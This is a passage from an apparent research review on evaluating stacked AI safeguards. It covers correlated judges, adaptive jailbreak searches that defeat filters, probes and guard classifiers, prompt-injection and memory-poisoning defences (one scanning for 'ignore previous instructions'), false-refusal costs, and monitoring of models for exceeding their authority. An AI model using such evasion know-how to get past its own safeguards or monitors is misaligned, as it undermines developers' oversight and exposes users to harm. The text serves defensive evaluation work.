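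Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

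The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the answer, explained only about 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Difficulty explained far more in Yang's study, but Yang measured it by the errors of other layers, and people's disagreement may poorly predict what models find hard.

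Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. The judges chose the better of two answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The effective number of judges doesn't measure accuracy, and Kohli's panel did different tasks, so this result doesn't show which panel was better. On 400 pairs of answers, three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93% of the time. The ten small judges were equivalent to 3.75 on the same pairs, and their majority vote was right 60% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

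The effective number can rise even as a panel's decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference answers, choosing cases where judges biased towards a particular answer position already favoured the option that the reversal made wrong. With 20% of the answers reversed, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority was wrong more often.

### Grading answers and blocking actions

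An extra judge can make a majority vote less accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. A stack, by contrast, blocks an action if any one of its models does. On the strict count, 19 harmful actions got past all four of Yang's models, compared with 55 for the best model alone, although the models' misses overlapped heavily.

The effective number describes how much the average verdict varies, so it doesn't determine how many harmful actions get past a whole stack. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and any two of them both miss 3%. The correlation is 0.22 for every pair, and the three layers are worth about 2.1 independent judges. But all three could miss anywhere from 0% to 3% of the actions, because the third layer could stop all, some or none of the 3% that the other two both miss.

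## Testing the whole stack against an attacker who adapts

The counts in the previous section came from harmful actions that nobody had designed to get past the layers. A real attacker can revise a prompt after seeing it fail, so a joint miss rate measured on fixed cases may be a poor guide to how often new attacks succeed.

### How fixed prompts flatter a stack

Collections of known attacks contain prompts that worked on earlier systems. If a new layer recognises these prompts, the measured attack success rate falls, even though a slightly different prompt might work as well as ever. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several layers protecting Vicuna, an open model from 2023, on the same 100 harmful requests in three forms: worded plainly, with one stock suffix attached to every request, and rewritten by an automated search that took the layer into account.

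| Share of requests blocked | Plain wording | Stock suffix | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe midway through the model | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard classifier | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Neither the filter nor the probe blocked any prompts from the adaptive search. An evaluator who tested only the stock suffix would conclude that the filter stops every attack, and one who tested only plain requests would rate the probe highly.

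*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper tested each defence alone, but a stack can fail in the same way. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), existing attacks on a pipeline of safeguards succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

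Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing combinations of layers. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, did this with 15 defences. On two older models, a small prompt classifier cut attack success by an average of 54%, a larger one by 80%, and the two together by 87%. The strongest combination, which also checked answers and modified prompts, cut it by 97%. But they chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may leave out attacks suited to a particular defence. They did so because picking different attacks for each defence would have looked like cherry-picking, and testing all 19 candidates against every defence would have taken too many resources. The 97% is therefore best read as the protection against attackers who don't adapt to the stack.

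### Seven layers and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested how layers fail together when the attacker adapts. They protected Vicuna with seven layers and repeated the tests on Llama 2, which refuses more readily. Both are small models, with 7 billion parameters each. The main attacker was the automated search, which improved its prompts over 30 generations. The researchers ran it three times from independent starting points, for a total of 300 attempts against each layer. The second attacker was a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts.

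| Layer on Vicuna | What it does | Success of the search | Success of the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal numbers at an early stage | 75% | 21% |
| Anomaly filter | Looks for unusual text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Mid-model probe | Reads the internal numbers midway through | 73% | 21% |
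| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Scrambling vote | Takes a vote over slightly scrambled copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | Screens the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |

Only the last two layers made a clear difference against the search. The vote's effect was modest but unlikely to be due to chance, since 43 attempts succeeded only without it and 15 only with it (p = 0.0003 on McNemar's test). The other five layers left the success rate roughly unchanged.

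### Three meanings of failing together

A behaviour, in this study, is something harmful that a user might ask for, and a prompt is one way of asking for it. Two layers can "fail together" on behaviours or on prompts, and the study separates three quantities:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability** is the extent to which an attacker can reach the same behaviours past each layer, writing new prompts for each one.
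- **Prompt-level co-failure** is the extent to which the layers miss the same prompts.
- **The assembled-stack residual** is the success rate of an attacker who targets the whole stack as it runs.

Suppose one filter blocks all formal writing and another blocks all slang. An attacker can reach all 100 behaviours past the first filter by using slang, and all 100 past the second by writing formally. Co-vulnerability is complete, but no prompt from either set gets past both filters, so co-failure on those prompts is zero. Neither result shows how many behaviours an attacker could reach with both filters in place. The attacker may be able to reach all of them by writing in neutral English, but can reach none if the two filters together block every usable wording.

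When layers run in sequence, one that rewrites prompts can also make the pair behave in ways that separate tests of each layer did not cover.

Co-vulnerability and co-failure are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured co-vulnerability but described it as defences failing "on the same inputs". Yang measured co-failure, because all of his layers judged the same actions.

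### How much agreement appears with no safeguard at all

The layers on Vicuna at first seemed to share many weaknesses. Across the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard, the correlation φ between the behaviours reachable past one layer and those reachable past the other ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

To see how much of this the layers had caused, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate runs of the search against the undefended model. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62, even though no layers were in place to share a weakness. Some behaviours are easier to get out of Vicuna than others, and the search finds the same ones each time. Five pairs of layers had correlations above 0.62, the highest by 0.026. But the three comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair of layers measurably exceeded the correlation that the attack produces by itself.

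That benchmark needs several runs of the search. After two runs, no pair of layers was above it. The third run lowered the average by 0.038 and put five pairs above the benchmark.

A correlation of 0.62 is far from zero, so the result does not mean that the layers fail independently. It is also weaker evidence about layers in general than it might appear, because five of the seven hardly hindered the search. A run against one of those five is practically another run against the undefended model, so two of them should correlate at about 0.62. The control shows that a high raw correlation is not evidence of a shared weakness, but it cannot show whether two layers that both work would fail on different cases.

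The guard's correlations with the other layers were low, between 0.01 and 0.11, but its correlation with the likelihood filter was about as high as it could be. With miss rates of 3% for the guard and 72% for the filter, φ is capped at about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. So the search could also get past the filter for essentially every behaviour where it got past the guard, and the filter would have added nothing behind the guard.

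As a second control, the researchers scored each behaviour's difficulty by how often the search had obtained it from the undefended model, then calculated how much correlation remained between layers after adjusting for that score. Across the 15 pairs without the guard, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. They also fitted a model in which every behaviour has its own difficulty and layers otherwise fail independently, much as Eckhardt and Lee had assumed for programs. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed figure.

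The 71% may be too low, because three runs per behaviour give only a crude score for difficulty, which captures only part of difficulty's influence. The share also varied with the setup. It was 48% with the rewriting model as attacker and 34% on Llama 2.

### Layers that changed nothing

To measure the second quantity, co-failure on the same prompt, the researchers collected the final prompts from one run of all eight searches (seven against the layers and one against the undefended model). They ran these 800 prompts through every layer and the undefended model.

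On Vicuna, neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed on the model's own answers, so their results had a correlation of 1.00 with each other and with the undefended results. An evaluator without the undefended results would conclude from the first correlation that the two layers share every weakness. The anomaly filter blocked only 7 prompts and the mid-model probe 30, while the guard blocked 786.

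A high count of blocked prompts can mislead in the opposite direction.

| | Blocked on Vicuna | Correlation with no safeguard | Blocked on Llama 2 | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-model probe | 30 of 800 | 0.94 | 514 of 800 | 0.97 |
| Anomaly filter | 7 of 800 | 0.98 | 295 of 800 | 0.52 |

On Llama 2, the probe blocked 64% of the prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded as with no safeguard, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked far fewer prompts but stopped more attacks that would have worked. Block counts don't show this difference. Running the undefended model on the same prompts does, and it takes little extra work.

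### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has tested each layer separately might estimate the attack success rate against the whole stack by counting the behaviours for which the attacker got past every layer. The table compares this composed estimate for Vicuna with the result of running the search against the assembled stack.

| Stack | Composed from separate tests | Attacked as a whole | Best single layer |
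|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Mid-model probe and early probe | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-model probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and scrambling vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With the guard in place, so few attacks succeed that the three figures can't be told apart. Without it, based on the separate tests, six layers should improve on the best single layer by 17 percentage points, but the stack improved on it by 7. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, so the second layer added overhead but no measurable protection. This is unsurprising, since most of these layers had done nothing alone, but a developer who relied on the composed estimates would have expected a gain of about 6 points from every pair.

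Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the composed and actual figures to interactions between layers. That explanation doesn't fit the two filters in the third row. They block almost nothing on Vicuna, so they have little to interact with, yet their gap is about as large as the others.

Randomness in the search offers a simpler explanation. Against the undefended model, one run succeeds on 74% of behaviours. Two runs with a correlation of 0.62 both succeed on only

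0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

or 67%. Requiring two separate runs to succeed therefore lowers the figure by 7 points when there are no layers at all, and the pairs in the table show gaps of 7 to 9 points. Requiring six runs to succeed would lower it further. The practical advice in the paper survives, because a composed estimate is too optimistic whatever the cause. But the data don't establish that the layers weakened each other. To test for that, an evaluator could compose the same number of undefended runs and see whether the gap is any smaller.

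On Llama 2, the six layers together let through 6.3% of attacks. The composed estimate was 1.3%, and the refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%. So on this model too, using all six layers was no better than using the best single layer. These figures are less precise because attacks on Llama 2 seldom succeed even without safeguards.

### The best layer depends on the attacker

The guard classifier is clearly the layer to keep against the search. It did much worse against the rewriting model, even though that model tried only about 24 candidate prompts per behaviour and the search tried about 720. The search surrounded each request with text that the guard classified as an attempted attack, whereas the rewriting model changed the request itself until it looked harmless.

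The ranking of the layers reverses between the search and the rewriting model when each attacker's success rate is compared with its own undefended rate. The guard lowered the rewriting model's success rate only from 22% to 19%. The refusal prompt, which had no effect against the search, lowered it to 7%.

A real attacker can try both methods, and the paired results show how often that would have worked. At least one of the two attackers succeeded in 76% of the 300 attempts on the undefended model, 76% with the refusal prompt, and 21% with the guard. The guard is still much better than the refusal prompt, but it adds 55 percentage points of protection instead of the 71 measured with the search alone, and it leaves a fifth of the behaviours for another layer to stop. Even this combined attacker used only two methods and sent single prompts rather than holding a conversation.

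### Little to measure when safeguards are strong

These figures come from 100 behaviours and two small models that are now three years old. The three runs against each layer use the same behaviours, and the correlation between runs is 0.62, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 134 independent ones (300 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)). The study's margins of error treat all 300 as independent and would need to be about 50% wider to cover behaviours outside the set. With margins that wide, the six-layer stack's 7-point advantage over its best single layer is very uncertain.

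Using weak models was deliberate, because measuring the correlation between two layers' misses requires misses. When all seven layers protected Llama 2, the search failed in all 300 attempts. The guard alone let through only about 1%, too few to measure a correlation. The method is therefore less informative about stacks that rarely fail, which are the ones developers mostly want to know about. Luo and Han had the same difficulty in pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, where attacks succeeded so rarely that there was little for an added defence to reduce.

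One way around this is to measure how much effort a successful attack takes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives an example in which a developer estimates how much effort malicious users would need to evade the safeguards. Two stacks that both withstand a day of attacks may perform very differently over a month. The institute adds that testing all safeguards at once is often difficult in practice, and estimating effort does not remove that problem.

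### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fixed test, both arms receive the same prompts. In an adaptive test, the attacker must be free to write different prompts for different systems. Both arms still need the same behaviours and model settings, and the attacker must have equal knowledge of the system and spend equal effort in each.

A test's conclusion can reverse depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks after equal numbers of calls to the target model. On one small model, the first of two attacks had the higher success rate after 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but the second had the higher rate after 100 calls (96.0% against 91.5%). A layer's apparent benefit could change with the number of calls in the same way, so success rates at several call counts are more useful than one final figure. When a stack is the target,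 a blocked prompt should also count as a call, because a real attacker would have used an attempt on it.

Luo and Han found that Vicuna answered 58% of harmful requests at least once in 5 tries and 98% at least once in 80, even though the requests used no attack technique. If an evaluator allowed 80 tries without an added layer and 5 with it, a layer that did nothing would appear to reduce the share of requests answered by 40 percentage points. Some published comparisons have used unequal numbers of tries by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks. For the 89% figure, an attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on a single answer. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

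Searches against the protected and undefended models should also start from the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a protected model with the prompts produced by the undefended search, so the protected arms received more searching in total. This made little difference on Vicuna, because the search already had no room left to improve. On Llama 2, the search succeeded 15% of the time against the undefended model and 50% with the scrambling vote in place, which made the vote look harmful. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the vote, the researchers took one of the runs and tried the prompts found against the vote on both systems. These prompts succeeded 53% of the time with the vote and 42% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent harm came from better prompts.

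If the attack success rate is higher with an added layer that only blocks, the attacker didn't search hard enough in the primary-only arm. Running every prompt from both arms on both systems corrects at least part of this imbalance.

Grading has to be equally accurate in both arms, and using the same grader doesn't guarantee that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy on answers to attack prompts was only slightly above chance. That figure exaggerates the problem for an ordinary test, because the sample contained only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful and left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the doubtful answers in the sample are the ones that decide whether an attack counts as a success.

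In the seven-layer study, the grader gave a different verdict on 4.7% of pairs when given the same question twice. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting these as failed attacks would have reduced the guard's measured benefit by 8 points. The undefended success rate would have fallen from 74% to 66%, while the rate with the guard would have stayed at 3% because the guard had blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by sending the 240 answers to a second grader. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers without knowing which layer had produced them. Using those labels raised the success rates by up to 6 points, but still left no pair of layers without the guard above the undefended benchmark. Errors of this size are too small to explain the guard's effect against the search,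 but they are as large as some of the differences between the weaker layers.

False successes become more likely as an attacker makes more attempts. If a grader wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, an attacker who collects 100 harmless answers to one request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. If an added layer blocks half of those attempts at random, only 50 answers reach the grader and the chance falls to 39%. The layer then appears to reduce the attack success rate by 24 percentage points, even though none of the answers were harmful. Evaluators can remove this error by checking every claimed success by hand in both arms, as Nasr and colleagues did. They would still miss harmful answers that the grader marked harmless unless they also read a sample of the failures.

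## Counting the harmless requests an added safeguard blocks

To find out whether an added layer is worth having, an evaluator has to count its false refusals, meaning harmless requests that don't get an answer, as well as the attacks it stops. Otherwise, a stack that refuses everything would look perfect, with an attack success rate of zero. The seven-layer stack on Llama 2 came close to this. The automated search never got past it, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it.

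### Why false refusals accumulate

In most stacks, a single layer can block a request, so a harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. The stack therefore refuses at least the union of what its blocking layers refuse. For two layers with false refusal rates f1 and f2, the union is

f1 + f2 − share of harmless requests that both refuse

Ten layers that each refuse 1% of harmless requests will together refuse 1% if they all refuse the same ones, 9.6% if they refuse independently, and 10% if no two layers refuse the same one. Overlap in refusals therefore reduces the number of harmless requests blocked, although layers that miss the same attacks add less protection.

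### Comparing systems at equal cost

Suppose a primary classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. With an added layer, the system misses 6% and refuses 3%. The layer seems to block another 4% of harmful requests while refusing another 2% of harmless ones.

But the developer could also have used those 2 points to make the primary safeguard stricter. Many classifiers score each request and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

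| System | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Primary safeguard | 10% | 1% |
| Primary and added layer | 6% | 3% |
| Primary with a lower threshold | 5% | 3% |

If the retuned primary safeguard misses only 5% of attacks, the added layer provides no benefit. If it still misses 9%, the added layer reduces missed attacks by 3 percentage points at the same false refusal rate. The stack should be tuned too, since different thresholds might let it miss fewer attacks at 3% false refusals. Sharma and colleagues tuned their request and answer classifiers together by trying many pairs of thresholds and choosing the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false refusals within fixed limits.

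Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a small classifier worked better together than alone. Each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the gain didn't come from extra refusals. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so systems that refuse the average user equally often may refuse scientists at different rates.

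A drop in false refusals can also be misleading if the safeguard has become weaker. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safeguards for AI systems that act in a physical or simulated environment, such as robots. One safeguard's false alarm rate fell from 26.8% to 18.1% when it received the agent's camera view as well as text. The agent also completed 50.7% of harmless tasks, up from 45.2%, but the image diluted the signs of danger that the safeguard relied on to catch attacks.

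Retuning the primary safeguard isn't always possible or useful. Refusal training has no threshold to adjust, and an attacker may push a classifier's score far below any practical threshold. In the seven-layer study, the mid-model probe on Vicuna blocked prompts that scored above −5.2, but all 300 prompts from the automated search scored −10.5 or lower. Lowering the threshold slightly could have blocked more harmless prompts without stopping any of these attacks. In such cases, adding a layer that detects something else may stop more attacks for the same number of extra false refusals.

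### Refusals that no layer causes alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the study's harmful requests, and on 400 other harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal.

| System | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 8% | 16% |
| Guard classifier alone | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
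| Union of the seven layers' separate results | 60% | 90% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

When tested separately, at least one layer refused 60 of the matched prompts. The assembled stack refused all 60, plus 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

If the layers only blocked requests, together they couldn't refuse more harmless prompts than the union of their separate refusals. But the refusal prompt and the scrambling vote both change the model's input, and the model might answer a question when only one of these changes is made but refuse it when both are. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions like this, though they didn't test these two layers as a pair on harmless prompts. They also suggest that the probes react to the altered generation, which seems inconsistent with their design, because the probes check the original prompt first. The guard classifier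 is not the main cause, because the other six layers together refused 82% without it, compared with 56% for the union of their separate results.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculate that the seven layers would refuse 81% of the matched prompts if they refused independently. Only 60% of the prompts are refused by at least one layer, so they conclude that the layers refuse many of the same prompts. But every layer's rate includes the 8 prompts that the undefended model already refuses, so the calculation counts those refusals seven times. If all the layers share those 8 refusals and refuse the other 92 prompts independently, the prediction is about 68%. The layers therefore overlap less than the study suggests, and the assembled stack's refusal rate is 15 points above the corrected prediction, compared with 2 points above the original one.

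The guard alone refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts and let through 3% of the automated search's attacks. Adding the other six layers raised false refusals to 83% and lowered attack success to 2%, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the guard to the other six layers raised false refusals by 1 point and cut attack success from 57% to 2%. Most of the full stack's false refusals therefore came from adding layers that gave almost no extra protection against the automated search. The guard missed more attacks when the attacker rewrote its own prompts, so the other layers had more to stop.

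These refusal rates don't predict how often the stack would refuse ordinary users' requests, because both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers had set the mid-model probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts, so a false refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the requests tested.

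### The costs of Constitutional Classifiers

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers that outside testers attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Its attack success rate was low, but few products could tolerate so many refusals. Sharma and colleagues later improved the method. The new version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the same attacks, although the testers had not designed those attacks against it.

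A separate version that covered only chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. This version also raised the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues based that estimate on token prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The classifiers were cheaper to run than the main model, but they had to read all of this text.

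Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor system needs about 1% extra compute and had a refusal rate of 0.05% during a month of shadow deployment, in which it judged real traffic without affecting the answers. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two systems covered different topics and were measured on different traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less (0.038% and 0.036%) but needed much more compute.

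The successor keeps refusals low partly because its first layer doesn't block anything by itself. This layer is a probe that scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses only about one in 110 of these suspicious exchanges, all of which would be refused if the probe blocked everything it flagged. But if the probe scores an attack as harmless, the second classifier never sees it, so the system can miss attacks that the second classifier would have caught.

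### Memory defences and costs other than refusals

A safeguard can make a system worse for ordinary users without refusing any requests. Some AI agents store facts from past conversations, and attackers can plant false ones (memory poisoning). In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how four defences against this affected the agent's performance when nobody was attacking. The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, and Bhowmik ran each system three times.

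Two of the four defences never blocked anything. One looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The other was meant to block messages that didn't come from the user, but the test treated every message as the user's. The remaining two defences used a language model, one to screen each message before the agent stored anything from it, and one to check each memory when the agent retrieved it.

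| Defence | Extra tokens processed | Messages blocked | Retrieved memories dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message screen | 1.5% | 0.4% | |
| Memory check | 3.0% | | 2.2% |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Combining defences added their computing overheads together. No defence measurably reduced the agent's accuracy, but with margins of error between 2.4 and 4.6 points, a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the message screen and with the full stack, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changes which memories the agent stores afterwards, and one conversation's accuracy shifted by 9 points under a defence that had blocked nothing.

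Accuracy also did not show how often the memory check withheld information. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so dropping 2.2% of them affected 14.9% of questions (8.0% in the full stack). A blind review of 50 dropped memories found that only two drops were justified. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, and in three of these cases the agent answered incorrectly where the undefended agent had answered correctly.

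An earlier version of the study reported that the memory check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But the defended and undefended agents used different language models, and changing the model without adding any defence accounted for 2.9 of those points. Even the corrected study provides little evidence about stacks whose layers block often, because these defences rarely intervened. It also included no attacks, so it can't show whether the protection they add justifies any loss of accuracy.

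### Weighing refusals against harm

Harmful requests are usually rare, so an added layer that raises the false refusal rate even slightly can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The added layer from the matched-cost example reduces misses from 10% to 6% and raises false refusals from 1% to 3%. It stops 4 more harmful requests and refuses about 20,000 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each additional harmful request it stops.

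Leaving aside running costs, the layer is worthwhile if

4 × harm per miss > 20,000 × cost per false refusal

The average miss must therefore do more than 5,000 times as much harm as a false refusal. If a false refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, a miss must cause more than $5,000 of expected harm. Help with a crude scam email might cause less than that, but help with a pathogen could cause far more. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster amounts to $100,000 of expected harm. The calculation should include only harm that the block prevents, so it should exclude a blocked request if the person rephrases it and succeeds a minute later.

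Even if stopping 4 harmful requests justifies refusing 20,000 harmless ones, the developer should still prefer the retuned primary safeguard in the matched-cost example, which stops 5 with the same number of false refusals. The number of harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. With 10 harmful requests per million instead of 100, this ratio would rise from 5,000 to 50,000. If there were still 100 per million and the added layer still stopped 4 of them, but it added only 0.05 percentage points of false refusals, the ratio would fall to 125.

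Small tests can't measure false refusals precisely enough for this decision. If a layer refuses none of 100 harmless requests, its false refusal rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, or 30,000 refusals per million harmless requests.

The total also doesn't show which users are refused. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a safeguard wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions (36%) that contained alarming keywords. Most users will rarely notice 20,000 refusals spread evenly across a million requests, but if those refusals mainly affect compliance lawyers, the system may become useless for their work, even though its overall false refusal rate is only 3%.

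## Evidence from deployed systems and from trials with people

A test can only include the harmful requests that evaluators think of. Once a safeguard is deployed, its developer can see how it handles the requests people actually make, but has much less control over other factors that affect the result.

### Three ways to introduce a layer

The most cautious way to start is shadow deployment, in which the new layer classifies live traffic but nobody acts on the results. Anthropic used it to measure refusals, and the same kind of log can also be used to measure added protection. If the new layer flags 500 exchanges that the primary safeguard let through, and reviewers find that 40 of them were harmful, the layer would have stopped 40 harmful exchanges and wrongly refused 460 harmless ones.

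The main threat is harmful exchanges that both layers miss. Reviewers read only what the new layer flagged, so they can't tell whether those 40 were most of the primary's misses or a small fraction. To find out, they would have to read a random sample of the exchanges that neither layer flagged. If they read 3,000 out of a million and found nothing harmful, there could still be up to about 1,000 joint misses, by the rule of three. Running the new layer silently also can't show how attackers would respond to its blocks, because it doesn't block anything.

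In a staged rollout, the developer turns the layer on for one product or country at a time. Attackers can then move to wherever the layer is still off. Suppose 100 attackers succeed on each of two products, and a new layer on the first makes half of its attackers switch to the second. Successful attacks fall from 100 to 50 on the first product and rise from 100 to 150 on the second. The layer seems to have halved the harm, although the total is still 200. Counting successful attacks across all products corrects this error, but it misses attackers who switch to another company's model.

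Rollouts also tend to coincide with other changes. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks with every launch since February 2026, and when it released GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. If misuse fell after such a launch, comparing the months before and after could not separate the effect of the classifiers from the effect of the new model.

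Random assignment by account solves the timing problem, because both groups use the same model in the same weeks. However, spill-over between accounts can bias the result in either direction. An attacker with three accounts, each with an even chance of getting the layer, has an 88% chance of holding at least one without it. If the attacker moves the attacks to that account, harm shifts into the comparison group and the layer's benefit is overestimated. If instead the layer leads to a ban for someone who shares jailbreaks, attacks become less common in both groups, which hides part of the benefit. Assigning linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card or an employer, to the same group reduces both problems. A developer may also be unwilling to withhold the layer from half of its users if it expects the layer to prevent a catastrophe.

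### Published results with safeguards on and off

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it published a direct comparison of a primary safeguard with and without added safeguards. It tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model operate a web browser, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. An automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The primary safeguard was the model's training, which rewarded it for refusing such instructions. The added safeguards were classifiers that scan incoming content and adjust the model's behaviour when they detect an attack.

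| Model | Attack success, model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards | Reduction from improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 11.8 points (86%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 11.9 points (86%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 9.6 points (80%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6.6 points (83%) |

The old safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's attack success rate by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The improved safeguards stopped a similar fraction of otherwise successful attacks on every model, but they lowered Opus 4.5's rate by fewer points because its training had left fewer attacks to stop. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker used all 100 attempts every time, those attempts covered only 22 to 32 environments, so the results are less certain than the number of attempts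 suggests.

Results from different system cards are hard to compare. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, when the model reasoned before acting. The safeguards cut the success rate by 31 percentage points, nearly five times the reduction for Opus 4.5. But the newer model is unlikely to be four times as easy to hijack as the older one, particularly since success rates without safeguards fall with each generation in the Opus 4.8 comparison. Anthropic probably tested Opus 4.8 with stronger attacks, so the safeguards stopped more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

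The benefit of safeguards also depends on the setting. The safeguards that helped Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen could not improve the result in a constrained coding environment, because all 200 attempts there failed without them, according to VentureBeat.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result for users, but it can't show what an added layer contributes. If the safeguards were on, we can't tell whether they or the model stopped the attacks, and if they were off, the model had already stopped every attack they could have caught.

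A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can also act as a layer. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Anthropic attributes the difference to the safety instructions, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the prompt.

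OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for serious misaligned behaviour such as exceeding its authority. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for such behaviour to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. It calls this monitoring an additional layer of protection behind the model's own alignment. The overview has no figures for Astra with the monitoring on and off, so readers can't work out how much protection the layer adds.

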